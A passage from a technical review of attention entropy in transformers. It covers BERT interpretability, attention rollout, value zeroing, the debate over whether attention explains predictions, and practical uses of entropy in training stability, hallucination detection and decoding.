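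Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, leave the heads as they are and change the projection. Their argument is meant to cover transformers, but their experiments use older networks with a single attention layer. They remove only changes that satisfy both equations, so the projected weights still sum to 1. They also claim to prove that the projected weights are never negative, which would make each row a probability distribution again. The claim is false as stated, because with the values 0, 1 and 2, the weights (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) project to (0.758, 0.333, −0.092).

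Even where the result is a valid distribution, its entropy isn't the head's entropy. All three rows in the table project to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which has an entropy of 1.10 nats, even the one whose entropy was 0 before projection. Naim and Asher observe that their projected weights are fairly uniform. A curve based on these weights would make attention look broader than it was.

### Whether non-uniqueness matters

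The head computed one particular set of weights. If their entropy is 0.2 nats, that remains true even if other weights would have given the same output. A layer curve therefore still correctly describes how the heads distribute their attention.

Different attention weights can produce the same output. Later layers receive only that output, not the weights, so a head's focus can affect them only by changing the output. Claiming that layer 6 is focused because later layers need a sharp selection of tokens therefore requires evidence that broader weights would have produced a different output, in addition to a low entropy.

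Patterns that recur over many texts are much less vulnerable. The alternative weights depend on the value vectors and would differ in every text, whereas BERT's head 8-10 attends from objects to their verbs across many sentences. Measurements on short texts, such as Ruscio and colleagues' entropies for sentences of 6 to 50 tokens, are also mostly safe.

A related ambiguity affects texts of any length. A layer adds up its heads' outputs, and *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) points out that infinitely many combinations of head outputs give the same sum. A researcher can avoid this ambiguity by recording each head's output before the addition. But the average entropy of 12 heads describes 12 separate computations, while the layer passes on only the sum of their outputs.

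### Positions that no longer stand for words

A weight of 0.8 from "apple" to "ate" in layer 8 applies to the vector at the position of "ate". That vector no longer represents only the word, because each of the seven earlier layers has mixed in information from other positions.

Brunner and colleagues estimated how much of the original word remains. They ran BERT-base on 408 examples from a paraphrase dataset, with an average length of 58 tokens, and measured how strongly the vector at each position reacts to small changes in each input token. If $x_i$ is the input vector of token $i$ and $e_j$ is the vector at position $j$ after some layer, the contribution of token $i$ is

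$$c_{ij} = \frac{\left\|\partial e_j / \partial x_i\right\|}{\sum_k \left\|\partial e_j / \partial x_k\right\|}$$

The contributions to each position sum to 1. The median contribution of a position's own word is 30.6% after the first layer and falls to 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12.

A vector can be mostly context and still show clearly which word it started from. The original word's 10.7% share is about six times what it would be if all 58 tokens contributed equally. The word at a position is always the largest single contributor in the first three layers, and it still is for 70% of positions in the last two. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map to recover the input vector from the last layer's vector, and it picked out the right token 93% of the time. This test is fairly easy, because the map only has to distinguish a token from the others in the same text.

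Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, applied the same measure to individual heads. They used 1,800 examples of at most 64 tokens, which avoids the problem of non-unique weights. In 90% of heads, the attention weights had a correlation above 0.85 with the contributions of the vectors that enter the head. When they traced the contributions back to the original words, the correlation was below 0.5 for most heads after only four layers, and the median was below 0.25 in the last four layers.

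The mismatch can change the conclusion drawn from a layer curve. Pascual and colleagues plotted the average relative position that each layer attends to. In English, German and Arabic models, early layers attend mostly to preceding tokens and later layers to following ones, which looks like reading from left to right. In terms of the original words, however, the English model draws on both sides fairly evenly after layer 4, because the positions that later layers attend to already contain a lot of preceding context.

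Pascual and colleagues also conclude that BERT stores general context in [SEP], because heads that attend mainly to [SEP] receive contributions from the whole text. This seems to contradict the no-op account, but the measure can't distinguish between them because it rescales the contributions to each head to sum to 1, which hides whether the head's output is large or close to zero. The [SEP] vector may well contain some context even if hardly any of it reaches the head's output.

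Entropy measures how many positions a head reads from in every layer, but in deep layers this is not the number of words it draws on, because earlier layers have mixed information between positions. A head in layer 12 with a peak weight of 0.95 puts nearly all its attention on one position, but Brunner and colleagues estimate that the word at that position typically accounts for only 11% to 14% of the vector there. A low-entropy head in layer 12 can therefore still draw on the whole text. The inputs to layer 1 are still the words themselves, so its broadest heads do spread their attention over many words.

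### Attention rollout

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to trace attention back to the original words by combining the attention matrices of successive layers. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, write it as

$$R = \tfrac12\big(I + A^{(L)}\big)\cdots\tfrac12\big(I + A^{(2)}\big)\,\tfrac12\big(I + A^{(1)}\big)$$

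where $A^{(\ell)}$ is the average of the attention matrices in layer $\ell$ and $I$ is the identity matrix, which represents the residual connection. Each row of $R$ sums to 1 and is meant to show how much of each original word reaches a position.

The formula treats all heads as equally important and ignores the value vectors, the normalisation and the feed-forward blocks. It also assumes that a token's new vector comes half from the residual connection and half from attention, which *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) calls unjustified. Under this assumption, the path that follows the residual connection through every layer of a 12-layer model keeps only $(1/2)^{12}$, or about 0.02%, of the original word.

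Repeated averaging also makes the rows of $R$ more alike. Biccari and colleagues measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total absolute difference between any two rows. It is 0 when all rows are identical and 1 when two rows put weight on entirely different tokens. They trained transformers of various depths to predict people's age from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements.

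If attention were perfectly even in every layer, the coefficient would be exactly $(1/2)^L$, because only the residual connection would keep the rows apart. The measured values are very close to this:

| Layers | Measured coefficient | $(1/2)^L$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| 9 | 0.0029 | 0.0020 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 |

So most of the decline with depth probably comes from the assumed factor of ½ and would appear in an untrained model too. Biccari and colleagues treat rollout as a description of how attention matrices combine, not as an explanation of predictions, and don't claim that training causes the decline.

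A vision model provides clearer evidence that nearly identical rows can be misleading. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.0022 for the 24 layers of DINOv2-L. If rollout described the model correctly, all its image patches would end up with nearly the same vector. But other researchers use these vectors to label individual pixels and estimate depth, which would be impossible if the vectors were nearly the same. The paper attributes the discrepancy to parts of the network that rollout omits and to others, such as the residual connection, that it weights incorrectly.

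Attention rollout is a poor way to correct an entropy curve. Each new layer replaces every row of the rollout matrix with a weighted average of the previous rows, so the lowest row entropy can never fall from one layer to the next. A curve of rollout entropy would tend to rise even if BERT's later layers were more selective than its early ones.

### The rest of the layer

The residual connection, the normalisation and the feed-forward block determine how much the attention step changes a token's vector. If the heads' total output is small compared with the vector carried by the residual connection, even a large change in attention entropy may barely alter the result.

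In 2021, Kobayashi's group extended their norm-based analysis to the residual connection and the first normalisation step. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) reports their finding that these components largely cancel the mixing, so each layer mostly preserves a token's vector. It objects that the vector on the residual connection already contains context mixed in by earlier layers. Both points can be true, because a single layer may change a vector only slightly while 12 layers together turn it mostly into context.

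### Value zeroing

The same paper proposes value zeroing, which tests how much a token contributes to the output of a whole layer. To measure what token $j$ contributes to token $i$, the researchers set token $j$'s value vector to zero in every head and leave all queries, keys and attention weights unchanged. They then recompute the layer's output for token $i$ and compare it with the original:

$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\big(\tilde x_i,\ \tilde x_i^{\,\neg j}\big)$$

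Here $\tilde x_i$ is the original output and $\tilde x_i^{\,\neg j}$ is the output without token $j$'s value vector. The score is 0 if the output's direction stays the same. The token itself stays in the input because deleting it, though simpler, would also change the attention weights, and the comparison would mix that change with the effect of removing the value vector.

The researchers tested the method on sentences in which one cue word determines the right answer. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", for example, BERT has to choose "do" rather than "does", and only "pictures" shows that the subject is plural. BERT gets 96% of these sentences right without fine-tuning, so it must be using the cue words. But its raw attention weights from the masked position highlight them less than random scores do. Norms do much better, and value zeroing does best.

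Two further tests check the scores against something other than the researchers' expectations. One trains a classifier on each layer's vector for the masked word to predict whether the cue is singular or plural, then compares its success across layers with the scores for the cue words. The other replaces each input word in turn and compares the drop in the probability of the right answer with the scores, combined across layers by rollout. The table gives the rank correlations before and after fine-tuning:

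| Score | With the classifier's success | With the effect of replacing words |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weights | 0.10, 0.08 | −0.10, −0.07 |
| Norms | 0.52, 0.56 | 0.19, 0.14 |
| Norms with residual connection and normalisation | 0.12, 0.17 | −0.08, −0.17 |
| Value zeroing | 0.65, 0.64 | 0.26, 0.31 |

A score doesn't always improve when it accounts for more of the layer. Norm-based scores do worse when they include the residual connection and the first normalisation, but value zeroing, which also covers the feed-forward block, does best. This suggests that the feed-forward block changes which context matters, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

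The advantage over plain norms is less certain than the advantage over raw weights. The first test compares only a dozen or so layers, and the classifier improves with depth, so any score that rises with depth will do well. In the second test, the best correlation is only 0.31, and rollout's errors may be part of the reason.

Value zeroing can also miss tokens that matter. If two words carry the same information, removing either one may change little, so both may receive low scores. And because the method keeps the attention weights fixed, it gives a score near zero to a [SEP] token that adds almost nothing to the output, even if [SEP] absorbs attention that would otherwise go to other tokens.

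Still, the results are enough to show that a layer with broad attention does not necessarily take in more context than a layer with focused attention. Entropy does not measure how much of the heads' output survives the rest of the layer or which tokens affect that output. It can show that one layer's heads spread their attention more broadly than another's, because this concerns only the attention step.

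Researchers could test whether a dip in the entropy curve also appears in what the layer takes from its context. Value-zeroing scores are never negative, so researchers can rescale them to sum to 1 for each token and plot their entropy next to that of the attention weights. If both curves dip in BERT's middle layers, heavy attention to a [SEP] token that contributes little can't be the whole explanation. If only the attention curve dips, there is no reason to think those layers draw on fewer tokens.

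## Whether attention patterns explain predictions

Suppose a BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews labels a review negative, and one of its heads gives 0.6 of a token's attention to "waste". This weight could support three claims. The descriptive claim is that the head weighted the value vector of "waste" by 0.6, which is true by definition. The claim about learning is that training produced a head that picks out words of judgement, which requires evidence of the same pattern in many reviews. The explanatory claim is that the model labelled this review negative because of "waste", which requires evidence that the label depended on that word.

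### Plausible and faithful explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction. An explanation can be one without the other. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the model only when the highlights looked sensible, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgements of an explanation can't test whether it is faithful.

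The weight on "waste" is plausible because a person would have chosen the same word. Researchers can only test indirectly whether it is also faithful, and these tests can disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

### Comparing weights with other measures of importance

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) started the main debate over whether attention explains predictions. Most of its models are BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions and keep a vector for each position. The model then averages these vectors, weighted by a single attention distribution, and an output layer turns the average into a prediction.

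They compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient of the output with respect to the word and the change in the output when they left the word out. For the gradients, the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes. On film reviews from IMDb it was 0.37, so the two measures put roughly two thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. The correlations were much higher, from 0.48 to 0.84, in a simpler model that processes each word separately before averaging.

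Low correlations don't prove that attention is at fault. Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients as ground truth, and they acknowledge that many irrelevant words could add noise to the ranking. But noise should also have weakened the agreement between gradients and the effects of leaving words out, and that agreement was generally much stronger.

Jain and Wallace's other experiments changed the attention weights of trained models and kept everything else fixed. In one negative review, the original weights highlight "waste", and the model gives a probability of 0.01 that the review is positive. They found very different weights that highlight "was" instead and give the same probability. Randomly shuffling the weights for this review changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

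They also compared the effect of shuffling the attention weights with the size of the peak weight. In many texts with a high peak weight, shuffling changed the prediction little, which suggests that the prediction didn't depend on the one word with that weight. An exception was medical records that the model classified as showing diabetes, probably because a few words in those records are almost enough to determine the answer.

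### Removing the items with the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and checked whether the model's decision changed. They then did the same with a randomly chosen item for comparison. Their main models classify reviews and questions using attention over sentences. In 84% to 90% of cases across the four datasets, neither removal changed the decision. When only one of them did, it was usually the removal of the item with the largest weight, so the weights contain some information about importance.

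A short calculation shows why a large weight can matter so little. Let the top item have weight $p$ and vector $h$, and let $r$ be the average of the other vectors after rescaling. The model's original average is $ph + (1-p)r$, and after the removal it is $r$. The change is

$$r - \big(ph + (1-p)r\big) = p\,(r-h)$$

The peak weight is only one of the two factors. The change is also small if the top item's vector resembles the average of the rest, because the text repeats its evidence or because the network has already spread the information across positions. Naim and Asher similarly note that several passages of a film review may each be enough to classify it. An unchanged decision therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the top item.

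Serrano and Smith also removed items one after another, in ranked order, until the decision changed. A faithful ranking should need few removals. In every model that mixes context before the attention step, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This fits the formula, because unmixed vectors differ more.

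### When an alternative counts against an explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They also argue that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one. They propose four tests, the simplest of which is to train the model with equal attention weights. If it does just as well, the task doesn't need attention and can't be used to test whether attention explains predictions. The table combines their F1 scores with Jain and Wallace's correlations.

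| Dataset | Correlation with gradients, by class | F1, learned weights | F1, even weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST (film reviews) | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.942 | 0.934 |

The lowest correlations come from 20 Newsgroups, where replacing the learned attention weights with uniform ones lowers the score by only 0.008. Because attention matters so little on that dataset, the low correlations are weak evidence against attention as an explanation. But attention matters even less on AG News, where the correlations are ordinary, so an unnecessary attention layer can't explain the low correlations in general.

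Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention varies with ordinary retraining. The weights were stable on SST but varied a lot for diabetes records in the negative class. Very different weights are therefore less surprising for those records.

They then trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while using different weights, with the loss

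$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

TVD measures the difference between the two models' predictions, and KL the difference between their attention weights. This worked on the four datasets they kept. On IMDb, the new model had an F1 score of 0.906, and its attention weights had an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.405 from the original weights, out of a maximum of 0.69. So alternative weights exist even when one trained model has to produce them for every text, but they are less extreme than those Jain and Wallace found.

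The last test uses fixed weights to guide a small network that processes each word without context:

| Weights given to the small network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

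The original weights are clearly not arbitrary, because they help a different network choose useful words. But the poor results in the last row don't show that the imitating model's weights are unfaithful to that model. A BiLSTM can carry information from "waste" to the position of "was" and then attend to that position. Its weights would then describe its computation correctly but be useless to a network that receives only the word "was" there. The test measures whether the weights mark informative words, which is closer to showing what the model learned than to explaining a prediction.

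Jacovi and Goldberg trace the disagreement to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace's test assumes that similar decisions on similar inputs require similar reasoning, while Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the assumption that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. Neither assumption is safe. Two models can label a review negative, one because of "waste" and the other because of "boring", so different weights could be faithful to each model. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest measuring how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and kinds of input. This approach suits the evidence better than a general verdict, since attention did better on positive diabetes records than on most other texts.

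### What carries over to BERT

These percentages can't be assumed to hold for transformers such as BERT. The models tested are mostly recurrent, with one or two attention layers, and the attention distribution being tested feeds the output directly. BERT has 144 heads, and residual connections let information bypass them. Serrano and Smith warn that models with several heads or with self-attention, in which the tokens of a text attend to one another, may behave differently.

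But the main reason for the poor results also applies to BERT. Attention is a worse guide to important words when the network has already mixed information between words, and BERT does this in every layer. BERT also has the problem of alternative weights, because different weights can give exactly the same head output on long texts. In the previous section's cue-word test, BERT's raw weights highlighted the necessary words less than random scores did.

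Naim and Asher defend attention by arguing that a transformer without it would perform only as well as its feed-forward blocks. This is a good argument that attention as a whole affects predictions, but it doesn't show that the largest weight in a particular head explains a particular prediction.

A study of BERT also shows how easily plausibility can be mistaken for faithfulness. Ballout and colleagues fine-tuned the model to name the winner of a game of Tic Tac Toe, which it did with 100% accuracy. The attention maps highlighted horizontal winning lines but not vertical or diagonal ones, which Ballout and colleagues describe as a limitation of attention analysis. But if x always moves first and the game ends with the win, the model can find the winner by counting: x has won if it has one more mark than o, and o has won if the numbers are equal. The maps may not have highlighted these lines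 because the model didn't need them. A person would explain the result by pointing to the winning line, but its absence from the maps doesn't prove that they are unfaithful.

### Whether a layer average escapes the criticism

Clark and colleagues reply to Jain and Wallace that they study what BERT has learned and don't try to explain its predictions. They consider it important that a head has learned a grammatical relation, even if the model doesn't always use it in a later task. This is a fair answer for their grammar results, which rest on accuracy over many sentences. The reply doesn't cover their suggestion that [CLS] attends broadly in the last layer to gather information for next-sentence prediction, because that claim is about what the attention is for.

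A layer-averaged entropy curve escapes the criticism when it is used only as a description, because it doesn't explain a single prediction or identify any word as the cause. But researchers often add that a layer is focused because accurate predictions depend on particular tokens at that stage. This is an explanatory claim about accuracy over a whole dataset, and the same objections apply to it.

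Jain and Wallace's shuffling test shows how little a curve of attention entropy or maximum weight across layers can help explain predictions. Shuffling a layer's attention weights among tokens doesn't change the curve. If the predictions change, they depended on which tokens received which weights, and the curve doesn't measure that. Otherwise, it didn't matter which tokens the layer focused on.

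A standard BERT classifier reads only the final vector of [CLS], which depends on the attention from [CLS] in the last layer. The other tokens' attention rows in that layer update vectors that the classifier never reads. In a text of 128 tokens, 127 of the 128 rows in the last layer's average therefore have no effect on the prediction, so it is better to plot the [CLS] row separately for this layer.

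### What intervention adds

The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) argues that changing a head and measuring the effect gives stronger evidence than plots or correlations. The simplest intervention, ablation, sets the head's output to zero. Another version replaces the output with its average over a dataset, which is less likely to give later layers inputs unlike any that occurred in training.

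Ablation shows whether the model needs a head, though with some uncertainty. A large loss may come partly from the unusual state, and a small one may mean that other heads took over. A head can also have several functions, so its removal doesn't reveal which of them mattered. Selective effects are more convincing. Kadem and Zheng describe work by Basile and colleagues (2025) on language models in which ablating heads associated with countries lowered accuracy on geography questions but not on other categories. (The review also credits Clark and colleagues with ablations that confirmed a hierarchy of grammatical heads in BERT, but their paper contains none.)

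Removing a head doesn't test its attention pattern, because it removes everything the head contributes. To test the pattern, researchers have to change the weights and keep the value vectors:

| Change to each row | Entropy | Peak weight | What a large loss of accuracy would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the weights | Same | Same | It matters which tokens receive attention |
| Make the weights even | Rises to ln n | Falls to 1/n | The model needs uneven weights here |
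| Raise the temperature | Rises | Falls | The model needs this degree of focus |
| Block one type of token and rescale | Rises or falls | Rises or falls | The model needs attention to those tokens |

Raising the softmax temperature in a layer with low attention entropy is the most direct test of whether that low entropy matters for predictions, because it changes only how sharply the layer attends. If accuracy barely drops when the layer's entropy rises to the level of its neighbours, the layer's sharper attention contributes little to accuracy.

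### Testing a claim about layer 6

Ballout and colleagues claim that layer 6 of a BERT fine-tuned on ListOps, the task with nested operations on digits, specialises in linking numbers to their operators. They base this on a few attention plots and entropy curves, and they didn't ablate the layer. In another experiment, they froze nearly all of BERT except one layer during fine-tuning, and reached 86.1% accuracy with layer 10 and 80.8% with layer 12. This shows that layer 10 is more useful to train than layer 12, but it doesn't show what either does in the fully trained model, and the comparison doesn't include layer 6.

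A testable version of the claim is that, in layer 6, numbers give more attention to the operator of their own sub-list than to any other operator. In most positions, this is also the nearest operator to the left, so a head that simply attends to the nearest operator would usually fit this description too. Numbers that follow a closed sub-list can separate the two explanations. In [MAX 2 3 [MIN 1 5 6 1 2] 1 [FIRST 1 4 2] 8], the 8 belongs to MAX, but the nearest operator to its left is FIRST. Entropy can't show which of the two the 8 attends to, but the attention weights can. If such numbers mostly attend to the nearest operator across the test set, the layer doesn't track the structure and the claim is wrong.

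If the description holds, the same measurement on BERT before fine-tuning would show whether the pattern comes from learning ListOps.

To test whether the model uses this pattern, a researcher could block attention from every number to its own operator in layer 6, rescale the other weights and measure accuracy on the easier version of the task. As controls, the researcher should block the same links in other layers and block an equal amount of attention to other tokens in layer 6. If accuracy stays near its usual 95% or falls just as much in the controls, there is no evidence that these links in layer 6 have a special role. The plots show a similar pattern in layer 5, so the researcher could also block the links in both layers together in case one layer makes up for the other.

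A more demanding test checks whether changing what the model reads in layer 6 produces a specific wrong answer. The answer to [MAX 2 3 [MIN 1 5 6 1 2] 1] is 3, but it would be 6 if the inner operator were MAX. The test runs the model on both versions, then reruns the first, but when the numbers in the inner list attend to their operator in layer 6, they receive its value vector from the second version. If the numbers learn which operation applies to them in layer 6, the answer should often change from 3 to 6. General damage to the model would rarely produce exactly that answer across many sequences. If the answer stays at 3, the model gets this information some other way, and the prediction may not depend on layer 6's attention to the operators.

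## Where attention entropy works as a practical signal

Attention entropy can help predict an outcome without explaining it. It is useful in practice if it improves a prediction or decision compared with simpler signals. When pruning BERT, adding entropy to a gradient score helped a little. Most other tests use decoders, although the work on unstable training includes encoders. In each case, the signal could come from text length, position or attention to sinks.

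### Entropy collapse and unstable training

Transformer training sometimes fails because the loss oscillates or grows without limit. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (2023), Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues at Apple found that attention entropy often falls to near zero at the same time, a drop they call entropy collapse. For example, when they doubled the default learning rate of a vision transformer, its attention entropy collapsed and training diverged.

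To test whether entropy collapse causes instability, Zhai and colleagues abruptly cut the softmax temperature to a tenth of its usual value during training. At epoch 10, while the learning rate was still warming up, this pushed entropy close to zero and made training unstable. At epoch 50, entropy fell less and the model recovered, though it ended with lower accuracy. Only the early cut raised the curvature of the loss past the point where training steps overshoot. A sudden loss of entropy can therefore accompany instability, but the temperature change also alters the gradients, and Zhai and colleagues say it remains unclear whether entropy collapse is the cause.

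Their remedy, σReparam, rescales each weight matrix $W$:

$$\widehat W = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma(W)}\,W$$

Here $\sigma(W)$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector, and $\gamma$ is a single learned number that controls the scale of each matrix. This keeps the attention scores from growing too abruptly. On an image classification task, all eight combinations of training settings converged with σReparam, while seven of the eight diverged with the ordinary method.

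The translation experiments include text encoders. The table shows how many of three runs failed for models with equal numbers of encoder and decoder layers. DeepNorm is an existing method for stabilising deep transformers.

| Layers in each half | Standard | Standard + σReparam | DeepNorm | DeepNorm + σReparam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

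In the failed DeepNorm runs, entropy collapsed in deep layers, including in the encoder's self-attention. Adding σReparam to the 50-layer DeepNorm model lowered its test BLEU from 29.2 to 28.3, so stable entropy doesn't guarantee a better model. σReparam also rescales matrices outside the attention heads, so its success in stabilising training doesn't prove that preventing entropy collapse was the cause.

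Text length can't explain the collapse in the vision transformer, because the number of image patches stays the same throughout training. Attention sinks are harder to rule out, since an average entropy near zero doesn't show which tokens receive the attention. Low entropy isn't necessarily a problem, so a sudden drop is a better warning sign than a low value. Ruscio and colleagues measured averages as low as 0.69 nats in working decoders, and entropy also declined steadily in the stable σReparam vision model.

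### Learning a known attention pattern

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a toy task with a known correct attention pattern. The model reads 16 random bits and predicts 16 output bits. Each output bit depends on three input bits at fixed positions and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. One output bit might depend on input bits 2, 7 and 11.

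The model, a one-layer decoder with eight heads, learned the output bits abruptly. For one bit, the loss fell to zero between steps 2,500 and 3,000, and the entropy of two heads dropped in the same period. The attention maps show these heads shifting from nearly even attention towards the correct input bits. Baherwani and colleagues averaged the attention weights over examples before computing entropy. This can greatly inflate entropy on ordinary text, but it has little effect here because the correct positions are the same in every example.

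Adding a constant to the scores of the correct input bits before the softmax made learning almost immediate. In a harder version, where each output depends on eight input bits, the ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but the model with the added constant learned the task in under 1,000.

The toy task supports stronger conclusions than a layer curve does, because the researchers can compare each head with the rule that generated the data and see which output improves when the head changes. A low point in BERT's curve doesn't show whether the attention goes to useful tokens, or which tokens would be useful. The intervention in the toy task shows that finding the correct pattern was the main obstacle to learning.

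However, the intervention tests the attention pattern, not its entropy. A head that divides its attention evenly among three bits has an entropy of 1.10 nats even if they are the wrong bits, which carry no information about the output. If an output depends on all 16 bits, the correct pattern is even attention across them, with an entropy of 2.77 nats. The model could learn this version of the task too. A drop in entropy is therefore a sign of learning only when the task requires attention to a few tokens.

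Text length is constant in this task, so it can't explain the drop. Based on the attention maps, an attention sink is also an unlikely explanation. Position is not a confound, because the heads are supposed to learn particular positions.

In a separate experiment on Pythia language models, the researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from one training checkpoint into the previous one. This recovered most of an ability that the model had gained between the two checkpoints. They excluded heads that were turning into attention sinks, but ranked heads by their effect on the right answer rather than by entropy.

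BERT may offer an encoder equivalent. Baherwani and colleagues cite work by Angelica Chen and colleagues in which BERT's loss drops abruptly as particular heads learn syntactic structure. Researchers could measure the entropy of those heads before and after the drop and compare it with the heads' accuracy on grammatical relations. Annotated sentences would supply the correct pattern for each relation, though BERT might not need that pattern to predict hidden words.

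### Detecting hallucinated passages

Here, a language model hallucinates when it adds claims that its source text contradicts or doesn't support. Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, trained a classifier to find hallucinated passages token by token. They used responses from six language models, with those passages marked, and ran each response through another model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get the attention weights.

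For each token and head, the classifier receives the average attention that the token gets from later tokens, the entropy of that incoming attention, and the entropy of the attention that the token gives out. Only the last is attention entropy in the sense of a layer curve. The table gives F1 scores:

| Method | Question answering | Text from data | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average incoming attention, adjusted by norms | 45.9 | 54.0 | 40.9 |
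| The same plus both entropies | 55.6 | 55.2 | 44.5 |
| All three features, raw weights | 56.3 | 55.3 | 42.7 |
| Llama fine-tuned to find hallucinations | 59.7 | 50.4 | 41.6 |

With norm-adjusted weights, adding the entropies improves the score by 9.7 points on question answering, but by only 1.2 and 3.6 points on the other tasks. Ogasa and Arase always add both entropies at once, so the gain may come mostly from the entropy of incoming attention. The fine-tuned model is the most useful baseline, and it scores higher than their method on question answering. Beating Lookback Lens, another attention-based method, means little because it found no hallucinated tokens in the summaries.

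Adjusting the weights by vector norms doesn't reliably help. It improves the score on summaries by 1.8 points with Llama but lowers it by 1.6 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whereas norms clearly helped in the tests on BERT. The classifier may not need weights that reflect each token's contribution, because it has separate features for every head and can learn how much to rely on each head.

Length and position could still account for part of the result. Ogasa and Arase divide entropy by its maximum, which doesn't fully remove the effect of length, and the classifier also receives each token's position. Comparing it with a classifier trained only on position and length would show how much the attention features add.

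They use only the attention between tokens of the response, which excludes the sink at the start of the prompt. But the paper doesn't mention rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1. Without rescaling, the entropy of outgoing attention also depends on how much attention goes to the prompt. This dependence could help detect unsupported claims, but it would be a different signal from how broad or narrow the attention is.

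### Choosing a layer during decoding

DoLa is a method for making a language model's answers more factual. It compares the next-word probabilities from an earlier layer with those from the final layer and favours words whose probability has risen. For each token, it picks the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from the final layer's. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) replaced this rule with two alternatives, one that picks the layer with the highest attention entropy and one that picks the layer with the lowest.

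They tested ten decoders on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives scores for five of the models on the MC3 measure, which applies to questions with several correct answers:

| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa | Highest entropy | Lowest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 20.6 | 30.5 | 28.8 | 36.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 22.4 | 32.9 | 35.4 | 34.2 |
| LLaMA-65B | 24.8 | 32.7 | 34.6 | 33.9 |
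| Mistral-7B | 25.6 | 29.9 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| Phi-2 | 21.9 | 30.3 | 28.7 | 34.8 |

Both rules beat ordinary decoding in all ten models. The lowest-entropy rule is better in five, the highest-entropy rule in four, and they tie in one. Since opposite rules both work, most of the gain probably comes from comparing the final layer with almost any earlier one. A control with random or fixed layers would settle this, but Sakai and colleagues don't include one.

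The large advantage of low entropy in LLaMA-7B and Phi-2 may still be real, but it could also come from the depth of the chosen layers. In LLaMA-7B, the lowest-entropy rule mostly picks layers 22 to 30, while DoLa picks layer 16 in over 80% of cases. Always using a fixed layer, such as layer 26, might work just as well.

Results are less consistent on FACTOR, which tests whether a model chooses the factually correct continuation. On news texts, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy falls from 67.7% to 45.2% with the highest-entropy rule and to 52.7% with the lowest-entropy rule. DoLa has a similarly low accuracy of 46.5%, so the problem seems to come from comparing layers rather than from using entropy.

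The rules compare layers for the same token, so differences in text length and position largely cancel out. Attention to sinks can still vary between layers, so the layer with the lowest entropy may simply be the one that gives the most attention to the first token.

Sakai and colleagues also report that using only head 6 of every candidate layer in LLaMA-7B raises the score to 38.4. Heads in different layers have nothing in common except their number, so the improvement is hard to interpret as evidence that one head is especially good at recognising facts.

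### Selecting tokens in reinforcement learning

When a language model learns mathematics by reinforcement learning, it writes out a solution and receives a reward that depends on the final answer. Standard training uses this reward to update the model on every token of the solution. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* tests whether attention entropy can identify tokens that should be treated differently. Li, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on selected tokens and measured its accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, including AIME, the hardest for this model:

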